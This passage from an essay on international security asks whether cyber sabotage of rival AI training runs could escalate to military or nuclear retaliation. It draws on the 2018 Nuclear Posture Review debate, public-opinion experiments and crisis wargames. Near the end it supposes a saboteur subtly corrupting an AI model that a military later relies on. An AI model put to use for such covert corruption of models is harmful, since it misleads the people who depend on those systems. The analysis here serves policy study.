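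| Attack | Russia | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware spoils one training run | Outside the sovereignty clause | Excluded | Effects far too small |
| A cyberattack shuts down most data centres and the power grid, and thousands die | Outside the clause on its ordinary meaning | Excluded | Could qualify |
| A cyberattack disables computers that nuclear forces need | Could meet 19(c) if retaliation would break down | Excluded by the pledge, though the Pentagon has doubted that China would keep it | Could qualify, and the 2018 review names such targets |

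### The 2018 dispute

A draft of the first Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review leaked in January 2018. According to the Benton Institute's *Pentagon Suggests Countering Devastating Cyberattacks With Nuclear Arms*, the New York Times reported that the draft would allow a nuclear response to devastating attacks on infrastructure, which officials said included the most crippling cyberattacks. A critical commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018) pointed out that the reporters acknowledged the draft did not say this explicitly. They relied on current and former officials to explain what the draft meant by attacks on infrastructure.

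General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disputed the story on 30 January. "We never said 'cyber,'" he told reporters, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaked NPR Draft Misinterpreted on Nuclear Response to Cyber, Selva Says* (2018). He rejected the idea that the United States would answer every cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but said it might do so if one killed many people, destroyed critical infrastructure or disrupted missile warning.

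The Pentagon published the review three days later. Defense News' *Yes, a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) found that the final text left out the draft's statement that strategic attacks "could now include" attacks on nuclear command in space and cyberspace. But the final text still listed cyber among the non-nuclear strategic threats that the United States had to hedge against.

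Reporters asked Robert Soofer, a Pentagon official who had helped write the review, whether a "debilitating" cyberattack could trigger a nuclear response. He said it could in the right context, and gave the example of an attack that caused thousands of casualties in an American city. Greg Weaver of the Joint Staff said the review was not meant to widen the range of circumstances for nuclear use, because Obama's policy had not ruled anything out either.

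Patrick Shanahan, the deputy secretary of defense, said there was "no automaticity" in how the United States would respond to a cyberattack. A defence official later said the context included whether other attacks accompanied the cyberattack and whether it might be a prelude to an all-out assault, according to CyberScoop's *Experts push back on Trump administration's call to respond to cyberattacks*.

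Officials had now said in public that a cyberattack could qualify, whether or not the text had changed the policy. Soofer's example is the best public guide to the scale they had in mind, and a ruined training run would fall far below that scale.

Thomas Countryman, a former State Department official, complained that the review did not explain why American conventional and cyber forces were inadequate against such attacks. Ernest Moniz, Obama's energy secretary, asked whether the government could quickly and confidently identify who had taken down the power grid. His question is even harder to answer for covert sabotage, since the attacker is trying to hide.

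The Biden administration left the question open in 2022. Its review dropped the examples, and a Pentagon fact sheet, *Nuclear Strategy and Policy*, referred only to "high consequence attacks of a strategic nature using non-nuclear means". Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, wrote that these presumably included cyberattacks. Foreign officials therefore still have to rely on Soofer and Selva's 2018 answers, and Colby's praise for the first Trump administration's policy suggests that these remain relevant.

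### Whether the public cares how an attack was made

American policy is based on an attack's effects, so in principle a thousand deaths from malware should count the same as a thousand deaths from bombs. Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether Americans agree, and described the experiment on the politics site Good Authority shortly before the 2018 review came out.

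The researchers recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure. The consequences were severe in some versions and milder in others. The researchers then asked what retaliation people would support.

When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55% if it was conventional and 62% if it was nuclear. Kreps and Schneider concluded that Americans would see nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive, which would make the threat less credible. They suggested that support was lower for cyberattacks because people may be unable to imagine one as deadly as 11 September, or may doubt that anyone could identify the attacker. Another possible reason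 they gave is that deaths from a failed water supply come days later and without visible explosions.

The exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Mechanical Turk workers are not a representative sample of Americans. The design also implies at least six groups. If they were equal in size, each had at most about 180 people, which gives each percentage a margin of error of at least seven points. The figures are for airstrikes, so they are only indirect evidence of public attitudes to nuclear retaliation. A president might also ignore public opinion in a crisis.

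A later experiment supports part of the finding. Leal and Musgrave (2023) varied several features of a hypothetical cyberattack and found that Americans preferred to retaliate in kind, but became more willing to escalate as deaths and economic damage rose. Sabotage that ruined a $10 billion AI project might therefore provoke more anger than its death toll alone would.

### What players did in crisis games

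*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied a more dangerous kind of cyberattack, on the networks that control nuclear weapons. In its wargame, 580 players acted as a country's leaders in a crisis with another nuclear power. Some groups learned that their own nuclear command network had a weakness, some had a way into the enemy's network, some had both and some had neither.

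The researchers found no sign in the games that fear of losing control of their weapons gave leaders an immediate incentive to fire them early, although many theorists had expected it would. The researchers were more worried about overconfidence, because players with a way into the enemy's network were tempted to attack its nuclear forces more aggressively. Weaknesses in a group's own network also encouraged it to delegate or automate launch authority, which could make accidental use more likely.

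Even players with a flaw in their nuclear command did not rush to use nuclear weapons, which is mildly reassuring about how a government would react to discovering malware in its data centres. The results are less reassuring about the saboteur, because a state that broke into a data centre to spoil a training run and found nuclear-related systems there might be tempted to keep that access for a war. But the players had no cities to lose, so the games are better evidence of how people reason than of how often real leaders would escalate.

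*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding et al., 2025) describes three games run at CSIS about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. Senior experts from government, industry and universities played cabinet members, and at the end the researchers asked them whether the country was at war.

| Attacker | Attack | Deaths | Confidence about the attacker | Answered "at war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
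| Russia | Winter blackout | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Contaminated water in Chicago, during a blockade of Taiwan | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | All but one |

Players wanted military strikes on Iran at once, and some suggested removing its government. They were much more cautious about Russia and China because they feared a world war and were unsure who was responsible. Most said the attacker's intent did not matter. If real officials thought the same way, a saboteur who meant to damage only an AI project could not expect much leniency.

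The games cannot show which factor mattered most, because the deadliest attack also came from the weakest adversary and had the clearest attribution. The groups were also small, so one player changing their mind would have moved the Russian result by ten percentage points. Harding and colleagues want to run 30 to 40 more games to separate the factors.

A larger study, *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026), suggests that governments could do more to deter sabotage. It analysed 394 games with 1,090 players. In each turn, players chose an action, received any threats from other players and could then change their choice. Threats deterred cyber operations about as often as conventional attacks, but players used them far less often against cyber operations. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals being free to sabotage one another's projects. A state building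 superintelligence might deter much of this sabotage by making clear threats.

None of these games was about an AI race. The CSIS players faced blackouts and contaminated water, but did not have to consider whether a rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. Leaders who believed that sabotage had cost them the lead in superintelligence might react more strongly than players who had lost electricity for a few days.

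### Why sabotage usually stays below war

A deniable attack gives the victim a way to avoid retaliating. A Chinese leader who learned that American agents had probably spoiled a training run could call it a technical fault and quietly improve security. That would be much harder after a missile strike, because the public would know about the explosion within minutes.

Some sabotage is also reversible. Engineers can restart a training run from a saved copy, but would need months or years to replace a burnt-out building. In a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, Katherine Hasty argues that reversible effects give governments more options at the lower end of conflict, though she does not think cyber operations are inherently calming. The small number of deaths may also make a forceful response less likely, since the surveys and games both suggest that people become more willing to use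 force as deaths rise.

The historical record fits this argument. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) reports in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that researchers who study past cyber operations have found little evidence that such operations cause escalation. Scholars who start from theories of nuclear war are more pessimistic, and Schneider thinks both groups rely too much on speculation about how leaders would respond.

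The timing of an attack may explain part of the disagreement. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations can ease tensions in calm periods, because they give leaders non-lethal alternatives, but become destabilising in an acute crisis. Malware that a government would tolerate in a calm period could therefore look like preparation for war during a blockade of Taiwan.

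### How it could still go wrong

An attacker who plants malware can't control when the victim finds it. Suppose a saboteur subtly corrupts a model, perhaps only to delay a commercial product, and the victim's armed forces then install copies of it for planning and intelligence. If engineers discover the fault a year later, during a crisis, officers may no longer trust the systems they are using to judge the enemy's intentions. Schneider considers attacks that exploit trust in data the most likely to cause escalation.

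The victim might also blame the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage. In an invented example, developers attempt 100 large training runs in a year. Rivals sabotage two, and another 20 fail because of ordinary faults. Investigators recognise 90% of the sabotage but wrongly find sabotage in 10% of the ordinary failures. They would report about two real cases and two false ones, so a government that retaliated on these findings would be wrong about half the time, although the Department of Defense assured adversaries in 2018 that the United States could identify them and hold them accountable.

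Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) describes three ways a state could wrongly conclude that its nuclear deterrent was under cyberattack. It might attribute a third party's operation to its main rival. Malware might spread by accident from non-nuclear systems to nuclear ones, which is a particular risk where a cloud company serves both AI developers and the armed forces. Or the state might mistake espionage for an attack, because malware that can copy files may also be able to delete them.

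In testimony to Congress, *U.S. Cyber Capabilities to Deter and Disrupt Malign Foreign Activity*, Harding recommended that the United States assume any cyberattack on critical infrastructure is meant to be destructive, and warn that its response would probably include economic or military measures. Booth and Reddie's results suggest that a clear warning could deter some sabotage. But if investigators mistook espionage at an AI campus for an attack, a government that had only wanted to copy a model could face measures intended for saboteurs.
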